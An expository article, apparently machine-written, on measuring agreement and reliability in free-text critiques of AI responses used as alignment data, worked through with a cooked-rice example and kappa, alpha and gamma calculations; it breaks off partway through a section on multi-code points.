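# Measuring Agreement and Reliability in Free-Text Critiques Used as Alignment Data

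## Free-text critiques and the meaning of reliability

A free-text critique is a comment, written in ordinary sentences, on what is wrong (and sometimes what is right) with an AI model's response. Developers pay people to write critiques and then train models on them as part of alignment, the effort to make a model behave as the people who build and use it intend. The writer is the critic, each separate criticism is a point, and the overall judgement that often accompanies the critique, such as "mostly helpful", is the verdict. Critiques are reliable to the extent that other critics, or the same critics on another day, would raise the same points. Reliability is easily confused with whether the points are true, which is a separate question.

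Most human feedback on models is less detailed than this. A rating is a number or a step on a scale, and a preference label records only which of two responses someone judged better. Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, give the example of a model asked to summarise a text about how AI could transform industries and the ethical concerns this raises. The model's summary, "AI can change industries," is rated 1 for fluency and 0.7 for relevance, and the critique of it is "Misses the ethical concerns." A developer can tell from the 0.7 that something is wrong, but needs the critique to know what it is. Critiques in large datasets are longer. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, asked their critics for 2 to 10 sentences that open with a verdict on a five-step scale from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful".

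The usual argument for paying for free-text critiques is that they carry more information than preference labels. A preference label carries a single bit, as Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. A full demonstration of a better response carries far more but is expensive to write. A critique falls between the two, because a critic can point at the faulty sentence or suggest a fix without writing the whole response.

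The extra information in free text does not help with every task, though. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) used HelpSteer3 preference data to predict which of two responses the majority of annotators had chosen. One annotator's label provided most of the predictive information, and that annotator's written reasons added little. The label had an advantage here, since the target was itself a majority of such labels. For predicting how strongly an annotator preferred one response, the text supplied about 0.89 bits beyond the label, and shuffling the texts among annotators reduced this to roughly zero. Text therefore seems worth collecting when a developer wants to know what to fix or how serious the problem is, and much less so when the only question is which response won.

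Critiques enter training in four main ways. A model can learn to imitate them, as in Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Song and colleagues test two other methods. In one, the model revises its response using a critique and then trains on the revision. In the other, it learns to predict the feedback itself. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, train a model that judges responses, rewarding it when its critique matches the main points of a human one. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places training methods that use language feedback on a scale of compression, from showing the model the whole critique during training to replacing the critique with a single number.

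### The cooked-rice example

A constructed case makes the measurements easier to follow. A user asks an assistant how to store cooked rice, and the response has five flaws that a critic might raise:

- P1: it gives a wrong storage time, ten days in the refrigerator.
- P2: it contains no advice to cool the rice quickly.
- P3: it is much longer than the question needs.
- P4: its tone is condescending.
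- P5: it cites a page that does not exist.

Critic A writes:

> The response is partially helpful. Ten days in the fridge is far too long for cooked rice. The response also omits the advice to cool the rice quickly before refrigerating it. It takes six paragraphs to give an answer that would fit in three sentences.

Critic B writes:

> The response is partially helpful. I would not eat leftovers that had sat in the refrigerator for more than a week, and the assistant should not tell people they can. It also talks down to the user, who asked a normal question and did not need refrigerators explained.

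Critic C writes:

> The response is mostly helpful, and the steps are in a sensible order. It is far too long, though. It should mention cooling the rice quickly. I also tried to open the food-safety page it cites at the end, and the page does not exist.

| | Critic A | Critic B | Critic C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 wrong storage time | raised | raised | |
| P2 no advice on quick cooling | raised | | raised |
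| P3 excess length | raised | | raised |
| P4 condescending tone | | raised | |
| P5 non-existent citation | | | raised |
| Verdict | partially helpful | partially helpful | mostly helpful |

A and B give the same verdict and share one point, while A and C give different verdicts and share two. B and C share no points, but together they cover all five flaws.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

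Agreement is how far two or more people produce the same result on the same material. It describes a particular comparison and can be counted from the results. Reliability is how far the result would recur with other people or on another occasion, and agreement is meant to be evidence of it. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, calls an annotation process reliable if it is reproducible, and sets conditions for inferring reliability from agreement, including that the annotators follow written guidelines, work independently, and come from a well-defined population. If A and B discuss the rice response before they write, they will probably agree more, but the developer will know no more than before about what the next critic would say.

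Validity is how far a critique names real flaws that matter, and high agreement does not guarantee it. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, warn that two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Suppose two more critics grew up being told never to reheat rice, and both mark the response down for allowing it. They agree perfectly on that point, but the rule is mistaken, since it is safe to reheat rice that was chilled promptly. A developer who relied on agreement alone would train on a false criticism.

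A standard argument in the other direction is that there can be no validity without reliability. Artstein and Poesio reason that if annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the annotation scheme does not suit the data. This works well when every item has one right label, but it applies poorly to critiques, because a critic can be right but incomplete. B and C share no points, yet all their points are true. Their disagreement does undermine using a single critique as a full account of the response, since a developer who had only B's critique would not learn that the cooling advice was missing.

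Reviewers can overlap little and still be mostly correct, as a large study of scientific peer review shows. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. A second human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the criticisms that a first one made. Yet the raters judged 92.3% of the criticisms from each paper's best-rated human reviewer to be correct, and 79.1% of those from the worst-rated. These papers averaged nearly 9,000 words and gave reviewers far more to criticise than an answer about rice would, so the 25.8% is a poor estimate for critics of short responses, who may well overlap more.

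Measurement error can be random or systematic. *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation* (Artstein, 2012) compares a mercury thermometer, good to within 0.1°C, with an infrared one, good to within 0.4°C. The mercury thermometer is more reliable because its readings scatter less. This scatter is random error, which has no preferred direction, so averaging many readings removes most of it. If the manufacturer had printed the mercury thermometer's scale two degrees too high, its readings would still be the more consistent, but they would all be about two degrees off in the same direction. Taking more readings would not reduce this systematic bias.

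With critiques, the difference determines whether hiring more critics is worth the money. If each critic independently has an even chance of noticing the wrong storage time, one critic misses it half the time, three all miss it one time in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), and five all miss it one time in 32. But if critics generally do not open links, each has almost no chance of noticing the non-existent citation, and ten critics are almost as likely to miss it as one.

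### Three questions about agreement

A reported figure for "agreement" on critiques may answer any of three questions:

- Do critics raise the same points?
- Do coders, the people (or models) who sort points into categories, classify a critique alike?
- Do judges agree on which of two critiques is better?

How often critics raise the same points is a fact about the critics, but it also depends on what counts as the same point. In an example from Kim and colleagues, two reviewers object to the same figure, one because it lacks error bars and the other because colour-blind readers cannot use it. They have picked the same target but made different criticisms. In Kim and colleagues' data, another human reviewer had picked the same target for 43.8% of a reviewer's items, while both the target and the criticism matched for 25.8%.

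Two critics can reach the same verdict for different reasons, so comparing verdicts or preference labels doesn't show whether their critiques make the same points. Wang, Wang and colleagues describe a case in which a model and a human critic preferred the same one of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The model said that answer was better structured and called both factually correct, while the human objected to historical errors in the other answer. Such mismatches were common on HelpSteer3 data. When the models picked the right response, their critiques were still flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, the researchers counted a critique as flawed if it wasn't similar enough to the human one, so some of these critiques may have been true criticisms that the human hadn't thought of.

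Coders face a different task, because they all read the same words. One coder may file C's sentence about getting the rice cold under safety, while another files it under missing information. That is a problem with the codebook, the written categories and rules coders work from, and shouldn't be held against C. In the peer-review study, two scientists independently rated the criticisms of 27 papers. They agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but only 59.9% of the time on which of three levels of significance it had. These are raw percentages, and the first is higher partly because most criticisms were correct, which makes agreement by chance likely. It would be a serious mistake to quote the 85.8% as evidence that reviewers find the same problems, since the two scientists were rating criticisms that had already been written.

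Judges who compare whole critiques have to weigh different kinds of strengths and faults against each other. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which describes a model trained at OpenAI to criticise computer code, gives the example of one critique that correctly describes a serious bug but also contains a false claim, and another that makes two minor quibbles and no mistakes. Two judges can agree on all of this and still rank the critiques differently. In the OpenAI data, contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall. They agreed more when they were given a description of a known bug, and they agreed more on whether a critique mentioned that bug than on whether it contained nitpicks. With the rice critiques, one judge might put A first for catching both safety problems, and another might prefer C, the only critic who checked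 the citation.

### Why text is harder to compare than labels

Unlike preference labels, free-text critiques have no set of possible answers known in advance. We can list P1 to P5 only because the case is constructed. With real critiques, a developer has to assemble the list from what the critics wrote, so it omits any flaw that nobody mentioned. The developer therefore can't be sure how many points two critics could have agreed on, which is the denominator for calculating percentage agreement.

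Differences in length also make agreement harder to measure. The human reviews in the study by Kim and colleagues contained a median of 7 criticisms, ranging from 1 to 72. If one critic makes 7 points and another makes 20, at least 13 go unmatched, even if the second critic repeats everything the first one said. Some of the variation in length comes from the material being critiqued. HelpSteer3 critiques of code average 519 characters, compared with 339 for critiques of multilingual responses. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but that longer critiques were also more likely to include invented or trivial problems. A long critique can therefore look both more thorough and less accurate than a short one because of its length.

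Shared wording also doesn't reliably show agreement. A and C both write "far too long", but A means the ten-day storage time and C means the response. B makes the same point as A in almost entirely different words. A program that counted shared phrases would pair A's sentence with C's instead of B's.

Omissions are the hardest part of a critique to interpret. B does not mention quick cooling, perhaps because B did not know that it matters, noticed the gap but thought it minor, or stopped after two complaints. In none of these cases is B claiming that the response handles cooling correctly. If B had written that the storage steps were safe and complete, B would have contradicted A, but B only said less than A. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks a model's critique against a set of key points and labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect, which separates omissions from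 misstatements.

Even an explicit statement that a response has no problems is weak evidence that it has none. McAleese and colleagues ran their model critic over ChatGPT training responses that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Where the model reported a problem, other contractors reviewed the response with the critique, and in 24% of cases they said the model had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without a critique, second contractors rated only 6% of "flawless" responses that poorly. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the model had selected the responses in the first group, and a persuasive critique may also lead readers to see a fault that isn't there. But if responses rated "flawless" can have serious problems, a critic's failure to mention a problem should be even weaker evidence that there is none.

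Reading silence as a "no" also inflates the agreement figure. Artstein (2017) describes a search for gene renamings in a text of over 19,000 tokens (roughly, words), of which only about 200 are relevant. If two annotators each mark 200 tokens and have none in common, they still agree on 98% of the text, because both left nearly all of it unmarked. Similarly, a critic mentions only a handful of the many things they could object to in a response, so if shared silences count as agreement, B and C agree about almost everything.

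## Dividing critiques into points and coding them

Social scientists use content analysis to turn interviews, speeches and news articles into data, and the method works for critiques with little change. The researcher decides what counts as one unit of text and divides the text accordingly. They draft categories, partly from theory and partly from reading a sample, and write a codebook with rules for applying the categories and examples of borderline cases. At least two trained coders then code the same sample independently. The researcher compares their results, revises the codebook where they disagreed, and tests the new version on fresh material, because coders who see the old sample again may remember their earlier decisions.

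### Deciding what counts as one point

The unit to be coded could be the whole critique, a sentence or a point. Whole critiques need no dividing, but a single category can't describe both a complaint about storage times and a complaint about tone. Sentences are nearly as easy, because a program can find them. However, Krippendorff (2014), in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, warns that convenient units can produce meaningless data. For instance, cutting a radio talk show into 30-second intervals may separate a question from its answer. In the rice example, sentences work well for critic A, who makes one criticism per sentence after the verdict, but badly for a critic who puts two in one sentence, such as "Too long and talks down to the reader."

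When a critic calls a response too long and condescending, whether that is one point or two depends on the response. If the response is both because it explains what a refrigerator is, cutting the explanation fixes both problems, and they are arguably one point. If it is long because it repeats the storage steps and condescending because of its opening line, the writer has two repairs to make. A workable rule is to split a passage when a writer could fix one complaint without fixing the other. Coders need to see the response to apply this rule.

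Critic B's last sentence shows how much this choice can affect measured agreement: "It also talks down to the user, who asked a normal question and did not need refrigerators explained." One coder might read the second half as B's reason for objecting to the tone. Another might read it as a separate complaint about padding and code it with the complaints about length (P3). If the sentence is one point, A and B share one of the four distinct points they raise, and B and C share none. If it is two, A and B share two of the four, which raises their agreement from 25% to 50%, and B and C share one. Under the repair rule, the sentence is one point because cutting the explanation would probably address both complaints.

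One way around the problem is to have one person divide all the text. *Coding In-depth Semistructured Interviews* (Campbell, Quincy and colleagues, 2013) describes this approach in a study of 101 interviews with people at think tanks and government research units. The lead researcher and a student assistant often agreed that a code applied but marked different amounts of text. One would bracket a single paragraph, while the other would include the two or three before it as context. The lead researcher therefore bracketed the passages, deleted his own codes and gave the bracketed transcript to the assistant, so that both coded the same units.

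Bracketing passages before they are coded makes the codes easy to compare, but it does not test how the text was divided. The brackets also alert the assistant that a passage contains something worth coding. Campbell and colleagues accept that this might inflate agreement. They suggest bracketing the same transcript twice, with and without the surrounding context, and checking whether the two coders agree equally well on both versions.

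### Measuring agreement on boundaries

Two coders who each find two points may have found different ones, so comparing the number of points isn't enough. The strictest measure is exact match, the share of cases in which both coders marked exactly the same words. Token F1 gives partial credit. It is twice the number of words both coders marked, divided by the sum of the numbers of words each coder marked. *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a learner who writes "We put down the fire." If one coder highlights "down" and another highlights "put down", they have no exact match, but their F1 is 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.67.

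Neither measure allows for chance, and coders who mark long passages will overlap somewhere even if they mark at random. Krippendorff's alpha for unitizing corrects for this. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Critic B's text illustrates the arithmetic. Both coders leave the five-word verdict unmarked and mark the 25-word sentence about leftovers as one point. Coder 1 also marks the 18-word sentence about tone as one point, but Coder 2 splits it into two points, one of 7 words ("It also talks down to the user") and one of the remaining 11.

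To find the observed disagreement, take every overlap between a unit of Coder 1's and a unit of Coder 2's, and count the words that belong to only one of the two units. The leftovers sentence gives 0. Coder 1's 18-word unit differs from the 7-word unit by 11 words and from the 11-word unit by 7. The average over three overlaps is 18 / 3 = 6. (If one coder had marked a unit where the other had marked nothing, it would have counted at twice its length.)

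The expected disagreement is based on all ten pairs of the five units, regardless of who marked them or where. Two units of *a* and *b* words, slid past each other at random, differ on average by (*a*² + *b*²) / (*a* + *b*). Across the ten pairs, the numerators sum to 6,976 and the denominators to 344, so the expected disagreement is 6,976 / 344, or about 20.3. Alpha is then 1 − 6 / 20.3, or 0.70.

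The calculation can also include categories. When overlapping units have different categories, the words they share count as disagreement too, and the expected disagreement is adjusted to match. If Coder 1 codes the whole sentence as tone, and Coder 2 codes the 7 words as tone and the 11 words as length, alpha falls to 0.63. One critique is far too little text for a real estimate. In Krippendorff's worked example, with nine units, alpha is 0.515 for boundaries alone and 0.488 with categories, and he says that no standard would accept such data.

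This version of alpha skips any stretch that both coders left blank, so their agreement on blank text can't inflate it. But it measures disagreement by the number of words involved, which doesn't suit critiques well. If coders disagree about whether an 11-word clause belongs to a point, that can lower alpha more than if one of them misses the three-word point "Fake citation too" altogether.

Yann Mathet and colleagues devised gamma, a measure that treats units more equally. A program pairs up the two coders' units, allowing each unit at most one partner. Each pair gets a penalty based on how far apart the units start and end, relative to their combined length, and each unpaired unit gets a penalty of 1. The program finds the set of pairs with the lowest total penalty, divides that total by the total expected from randomly generated annotations, and subtracts the result from one to get gamma.

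In the example, Coder 1's 18-word unit and Coder 2's 11-word unit start 7 words apart and end together, so pairing them carries a penalty of (7/29)², or 0.06. Pairing the 18-word unit with Coder 2's 7-word unit, "It also talks down to the user", would carry a penalty of (11/25)², or 0.19. On position alone, then, the program pairs the 18-word unit with the 11-word one and leaves the 7-word unit unmatched, which adds a penalty of 1. If the categories count too, it pairs the 18-word unit with the 7-word one, because both coders filed those units under tone. Either way, the split counts as one extra point, as it would for a developer counting criticisms. This makes gamma the better fit for most work on critiques. Related versions of gamma report agreement on each category separately, which helps show which codebook rule needs rewriting.

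### A codebook for critiques

Codebooks usually draw their categories from both theory and a sample of the text, because categories from theory alone may fit the text badly and a sample may miss anything rare. Two of the fields below have precedents. Coyne and colleagues had annotators write each comment in two parts, an explanation of what is wrong and why, and a suggested edit. The evidence field follows the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, which separates a claim from the data and reasoning behind it. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) applied that model to peer reviews. A developer should treat the codebook as a draft and read a few dozen of their own critiques to see which complaints it doesn't fit.

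| Field | What the coder records | Rule for borderline cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw alleged | Wrong fact, missing content, excess length, tone, sourcing, faulty reasoning, ignored instruction, or other | Record the defect, not the danger it creates. Missing safety advice is "missing content". |
| Location | The part criticised, "whole response", or "absent" | An omission is "absent" even if the critic says where the content should go. |
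| Severity | High: could harm the user. Medium: could mislead the user or stop them from checking the answer. Low: makes the response worse to read. | Assume the criticism is true, and ignore strong wording. |
| Evidence offered | None, a detail from the exchange, the critic's own practice, or an outside check | Repeating the complaint more forcefully is not evidence. |
| Change requested | The change in a few words, or "none" | A stated target counts ("would fit in three sentences"). An obvious remedy that the critic leaves unstated does not. |
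| Checkable | From the response, from an outside source, or not checkable because it is a judgement | Code the criticism itself. Anyone can count six paragraphs, but whether six is too many is a judgement. |

The three rice critiques contain eight points between them. Coders leave out the verdicts and C's praise for the order of the steps.

| Critic and point | Flaw | Location | Severity | Evidence | Change requested | Checkable |
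|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, P1 | wrong fact | storage time | high | none | none | outside source |
| A, P2 | missing content | absent | high | none | none | response |
| A, P3 | excess length | whole response | low | detail | cut to three sentences | judgement |
| B, P1 | wrong fact | storage time | high | own practice | stop giving this advice | outside source |
| B, P4 | tone | explanation of refrigerators | low | detail | none | judgement |
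| C, P2 | missing content | absent | high | none | mention quick cooling | response |
| C, P3 | excess length | whole response | low | none | none | judgement |
| C, P5 | sourcing | citation at the end | medium | outside check | none | outside source |

With separate fields, C's sentence about cooling can be coded as missing content with high severity, which settles the earlier disagreement over whether it belongs under safety or missing information. The fields also record differences that the list of flaws leaves out. A and B both object to the storage time, but neither offers evidence that would convince a sceptic, and only C checked anything outside the exchange. Five of the eight points are checkable, so a developer could have someone verify them before training on them.

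Severity will probably be the hardest field to code consistently. In the study by Kim and colleagues, two scientists agreed much less often on how significant a criticism was than on whether it was correct.

Merging categories can raise agreement, but it can also remove useful distinctions. Campbell and colleagues dropped and merged codes that their coders confused, but kept the distinctions their project needed. They ended up with 60 codes, and kept these manageable by going through each transcript twice, with half of the codes each time. If a developer merged "tone" and "excess length" into "style", coders would rarely disagree about which category applied, but a critic who only found the response long-winded and one who only found it condescending would appear to have made the same criticism.

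### Training coders and revising the rules

Coyne and colleagues provide a good example of revising annotation guidelines. Two annotators with experience teaching English worked in parallel on errors from a corpus of learners' writing. For each error, they chose one of 81 tags, highlighted the words the comment was about, wrote feedback, and recorded whether the error followed a general rule and whether their suggestion was a direct correction or a hint. They annotated three batches of 114, 114 and 228 errors, discussing disagreements and updating the guidelines between batches. After the first batch, they rewrote the guidance on highlighting so that a highlight had to contain every word to be edited but could extend further where the comment needed it, as with "put down".

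| Agreement between the two annotators | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight, exact match | 18.4% | 51.8% | 54.3% |
| Highlight, token F1 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Error tag, exact match | 63.2% | 69.3% | 76.3% |
| General rule or not, exact match | 70.2% | 74.6% | 80.3% |
| Direct correction or hint, exact match | 62.3% | 70.2% | 80.3% |

Every measure improved, but exact agreement on highlights rose by 33 percentage points straight after the rewrite, while the other exact-match figures rose by between 4 and 8. Practice would presumably have helped all of them, so the new guidance probably accounts for most of the jump. Each batch was new, so the annotators couldn't have been repeating remembered answers. The figures don't separate the effect of the written rule from that of the conversations around it. Both annotators were co-authors of the study and had talked through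 their disagreements, so they may have come to share habits that never reached the guidelines. A developer could test this by giving the guidelines to two people who had never met the original pair.

Discussion can also raise agreement without improving the codebook. In Campbell and colleagues' study, agreement between coders working separately levelled off at 54%. They then talked through their differences on another transcript and reached 96%. The student gave way to the lead researcher in 69% of the disagreements they resolved. Campbell and colleagues think this was because the lead researcher knew the subject better, but they concede that they can't rule out deference. Negotiation is a reasonable way to produce a final set of codes, but the 54% from separate coding is the better guide to reliability.

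Strict training has a similar drawback. Campbell and colleagues describe another project that dismissed coders who were still unreliable after four rounds. The agreement among the remaining coders applies only to people who could pass the same test, so a developer who hires new coders later will have to test them too.

### Coding peer-review points under five schemes

Yang and colleagues worked on a much larger scale. They took reviews of 11,560 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025, and had language models write further reviews of the same papers. They split the reviews into separate weaknesses and questions, and a language model coded each one. Weaknesses went through two schemes and questions through three, all borrowed from theories of learning and argument:

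- **Anderson's knowledge types:** whether a weakness concerns facts, procedures, concepts, or the authors' awareness of their own work's limits and significance.
- **Toulmin's argument model:** whether a weakness is a bare claim or comes with data, reasoning, wider support, a qualification or a reply to objections.
- **Graesser's question depth:** whether a question is shallow, intermediate or deep.
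- **The SOLO taxonomy:** whether a question concerns an isolated detail or asks the authors to connect several parts of the study.
- **Hattie's feedback functions:** whether a question asks for a fix, an explanation or a future improvement.

Coders apply Toulmin's elements as separate yes-or-no labels, since one criticism can contain both data and a qualification. Making coders choose one label would create disagreements that have nothing to do with the text.

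To check the coding, Yang and colleagues compared people's labels for 300 of the points with those of two models, using six broader measures derived from the schemes. Kappa, an agreement statistic that corrects for chance, ranged from 0.31 to 0.58 for Gemma 3, which coded the data for the main analysis, and from 0.62 to 0.79 for Qwen3. Gemma 3 agreed least with people on whether a weakness came with reasoning. One of the main findings, that model-written reviews argue their criticisms more fully than human ones, depends on that kind of label. Most of the differences between human and model reviews kept the same direction when Yang and colleagues changed the models, so the directions are more trustworthy than the sizes. Each comparison is between people and a model, so these figures do not show how well two trained people would agree.

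The audit checked the labels on points but not how reviews were divided into points, which could affect the comparison. Yang and colleagues counted an average of about 7 weaknesses in each human review and about 13 in each Gemma 3 review. Weaknesses of concept or significance made up 45% of those in human reviews and 38% of those in Gemma 3's. Suppose a person writes "the experiments use too few datasets, seeds and baselines" and a model makes the same criticism in three bullet points. If reviews are divided according to their layout, the model's review has two extra procedural weaknesses, and its share of conceptual ones falls. Such formatting differences could explain some of the gap between 45% and 38%, though it is hard to say how much.

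### The dispute over intercoder reliability

All of this assumes that two coders should reach the same result, and qualitative researchers disagree about that. Lakens (2026) considers it obvious that independent teams analysing the same qualitative data should reach the same conclusions, but admits that he had never thought to check this for interviews, even though he routinely double-coded other material. O'Connor and Joffe (2020), in *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research*, acknowledge that some colleagues consider such checks inappropriate or unnecessary, but argue that they make the analysis more systematic and easier to communicate, among other benefits.

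Braun and Clarke, the psychologists who developed the widely used method of reflexive thematic analysis, object to being held to this standard. They describe an anonymous reviewer who told them to explain how they had tried to "avoid bias". In their method, the analyst's perspective helps produce the interpretation, so removing it would change the kind of analysis rather than make it cleaner. They don't deny that other methods have other aims. The University of Auckland's *Answers to frequently asked questions* on the method distinguishes reflexive analysis from "coding reliability" approaches, such as Joffe's, in which several independent coders apply a structured codebook.

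The two sides are partly defending different kinds of research. McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, ask what reliability would mean for an auto-ethnography, a study in which researchers write about their own experience. But the two sides also disagree about whether an interpretation that only one analyst would reach can count as a finding. Lakens's position implies that it can't, while for Braun and Clarke it can.

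For critiques, Lakens's side has the better argument whenever a label is acted on without review. If a developer drops every point coded "low severity" before training, and another coder would have called half of them "high", then what the model learns depends on which coder labelled the points. The same argument applies when labels are used to compare critics or to report how often a flaw occurs.

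Braun and Clarke's argument fits exploratory reading, which is done before a codebook exists or to find problems the codebook has no category for. An analyst might notice that critic B writes as a home cook and critic C as a fact-checker, and wonder whether critics take on different roles depending on how they understand the job. A second analyst could easily miss this and notice something else, which is no reason to discard the idea. But if the first analyst then reports that a third of critics write as home cooks, other coders should be able to reproduce that count.

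## Agreement statistics for coded critiques

Suppose two coders independently decide whether each of 100 critiques alleges a factual error. Both say yes to 40, and both say no to 30. The first coder alone says yes to 20, and the second coder alone says yes to 10.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| First coder: no | 10 | 30 | 40 |
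| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Percent agreement, or observed agreement, is the share of items to which both coders gave the same code. Here it is (40 + 30) / 100 = 0.70, so 70% of the critiques would have kept their label if the other coder had coded them, which is often what a developer wants to know.

Coders who never read the critiques would still agree some of the time, and how often depends on the number of codes and how often each is used. Artstein and Poesio point out that two people choosing at random between two codes agree half the time, but only a third of the time with three codes. If both choose at random between two codes but pick the same one 95% of the time, they agree on 90.5% of items. An agreement of 0.70 on a yes-or-no code is therefore much weaker than 0.70 on eight types of flaw.

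### Correcting for chance

As Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999) recount in *Beyond kappa*, Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to measure agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce. The expected agreement comes from how often each coder says yes. The first coder does so for 60% of critiques and the second for 50%. If neither paid any attention to the content, they would both say yes to 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% and both say no to 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so the expected agreement is 0.50. Then:

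kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

The coders agreed on 70 of 100 critiques. Chance alone would have produced agreement on 50, so they achieved 20 of the 50 possible agreements beyond chance, for a kappa of 0.4. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when coders agree less often than expected by chance.

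Krippendorff's alpha works the same way for codes as for boundaries, as Krippendorff (2011) shows in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*. The observed disagreement is now the share of critiques with different codes, 0.30. The expected disagreement is the chance that two codes drawn at random from the pool of all 200, 110 yes and 90 no, differ. This is 2 × 110 × 90 / (200 × 199), or 0.497. Alpha is 1 − 0.30 / 0.497, which also rounds to 0.40.

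Kappa and alpha diverge when one coder says yes much more often than the other. If the first coder had said yes and the second no in all 30 disagreements, percent agreement would still be 0.70, and alpha would still be 0.40 because the pool would still hold 110 yes codes. But the first coder would say yes to 70% of critiques and the second to 40%, so expected agreement would fall to 0.46 and kappa would rise to 0.44. It seems odd for kappa to rise when the disagreement becomes entirely one-sided.

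Artstein and Poesio defend kappa with the example of two stock analysts, an optimist who usually says buy and a pessimist who usually says sell. They will rarely agree, but when they do, their advice is more trustworthy than the same advice from two optimists. So kappa gives some evidence about the items on which the coders agreed. A developer is usually more interested in reliability, for which Artstein and Poesio recommend alpha or a related coefficient. With many coders, the choice hardly matters. In one of their studies, which had 18 annotators, switching between the two ways of calculating chance agreement never changed alpha before the fourth decimal place.

 

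Neither coefficient shows whether one coder says yes more often than the other, so a developer should always also check the table. In the original data, only the first coder said yes in 20 cases, and only the second did in 10. If both coders were equally likely to say yes, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in ten.

### Many coders and missing codes

Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to three or more people. It works for coders, and for critics when they choose from a fixed list, as they do when they give a verdict. Each item's score is the share of pairs of people who agree on it. For example, critics A and B called the rice response "partially helpful" and C called it "mostly helpful", so one pair in three agrees and the item scores 0.33. Observed agreement is the average score over all items. Expected agreement is the sum of the squares of each code's share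 of the pooled data. The rest of the formula is the same as for Cohen's kappa.

The name of Joseph Fleiss's kappa causes some confusion because the statistic generalises an older coefficient, Scott's pi, as Artstein and Poesio show. Like alpha, Scott's pi pools the coders' codes. Fleiss's kappa is 0.39 on the factual-error data.

Fleiss' kappa allows different people to judge different items, but every item needs the same number of judgements, as Real Statistics' *Fleiss' Kappa* explains. Critique data often don't meet this requirement, because one response may have five critics and another only two. Krippendorff's alpha allows the number to vary. It compares every pair of codes within an item and weights each pair by 1 / (*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of codes for that item, so each item counts in proportion to how many codes it has. In Krippendorff's example, four observers code 12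 items, and 7 of the 48 possible codes are missing. One item has only one code, which is dropped because it has nothing to pair with. The other 40 codes give an alpha of 0.743.

*Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) proposes alpha as the standard measure for coded data. The case is strong for critiques because one formula handles any number of coders, gaps in the data and several kinds of code. But the formula can't correct for gaps that occur for a reason. If coders skip the critiques they find confusing, alpha measures agreement only on the easy ones. A developer also needs to record "no" when a coder read the critique and found no factual complaint, and "missing" when the coder never reached it.

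### Ordered codes

Basic kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. This is wrong for severity, where a split between low and high is worse than a split between low and medium. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) introduced a version that gives partial credit by assigning a penalty to each kind of disagreement. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average observed penalty to the average penalty expected by chance.

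Here two coders have rated the severity of 100 points:

| | Second coder: low | Second coder: medium | Second coder: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: low | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| First coder: medium | 10 | 15 | 5 | 30 |
| First coder: high | 0 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

The coders agree on 70 of the 100 points, and ordinary kappa is 0.52. Weighted kappa can take the size of each disagreement into account, here with a penalty of 0.5 for one step and 1 for two steps. All 30 disagreements are one step apart, so the average observed penalty is 30 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.15. By chance, the coders would split between low and medium on 30% of points, between medium and high on 12%, and between low and high on 20%, so the average expected penalty is 0.15 + 0.06 + 0.20 = 0.41. Weighted kappa is 1 − 0.15 / 0.41 = 0.63.

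If the penalty for disagreement grows with the square of the distance, a one-step disagreement has a penalty of only 0.25 and weighted kappa rises to 0.75. All three calculations use the same coding. A developer should therefore choose the penalties before seeing the data, ideally based on how the labels will be used, and publish them with the result. If points coded "high" go to a safety team and all others go straight into training, a disagreement between medium and high matters more than one between low and medium, and equal penalties for the two are hard to justify.

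For ordered codes, alpha replaces the match-or-mismatch rule with a distance. Krippendorff's ordinal distance depends on how many codes lie between two levels in the pooled data. The severity data contain 100 low codes, 60 medium and 40 high, which puts low and medium 80 apart and medium and high 50 apart. The formula squares these distances, which gives an alpha of 0.73. It therefore penalizes a split between medium and high less than half as much as one between low and medium, because "high" is less common than "low". A developer who cares most about harmful responses would want the larger penalty on the split between medium and high, so custom distances would be better.

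### Several codes on one point

Coders sometimes need to give a point more than one code. One coder might file B's complaint about the condescending explanation under tone alone, while another files it under both tone and excess length. Scoring this as a complete mismatch would be too harsh.

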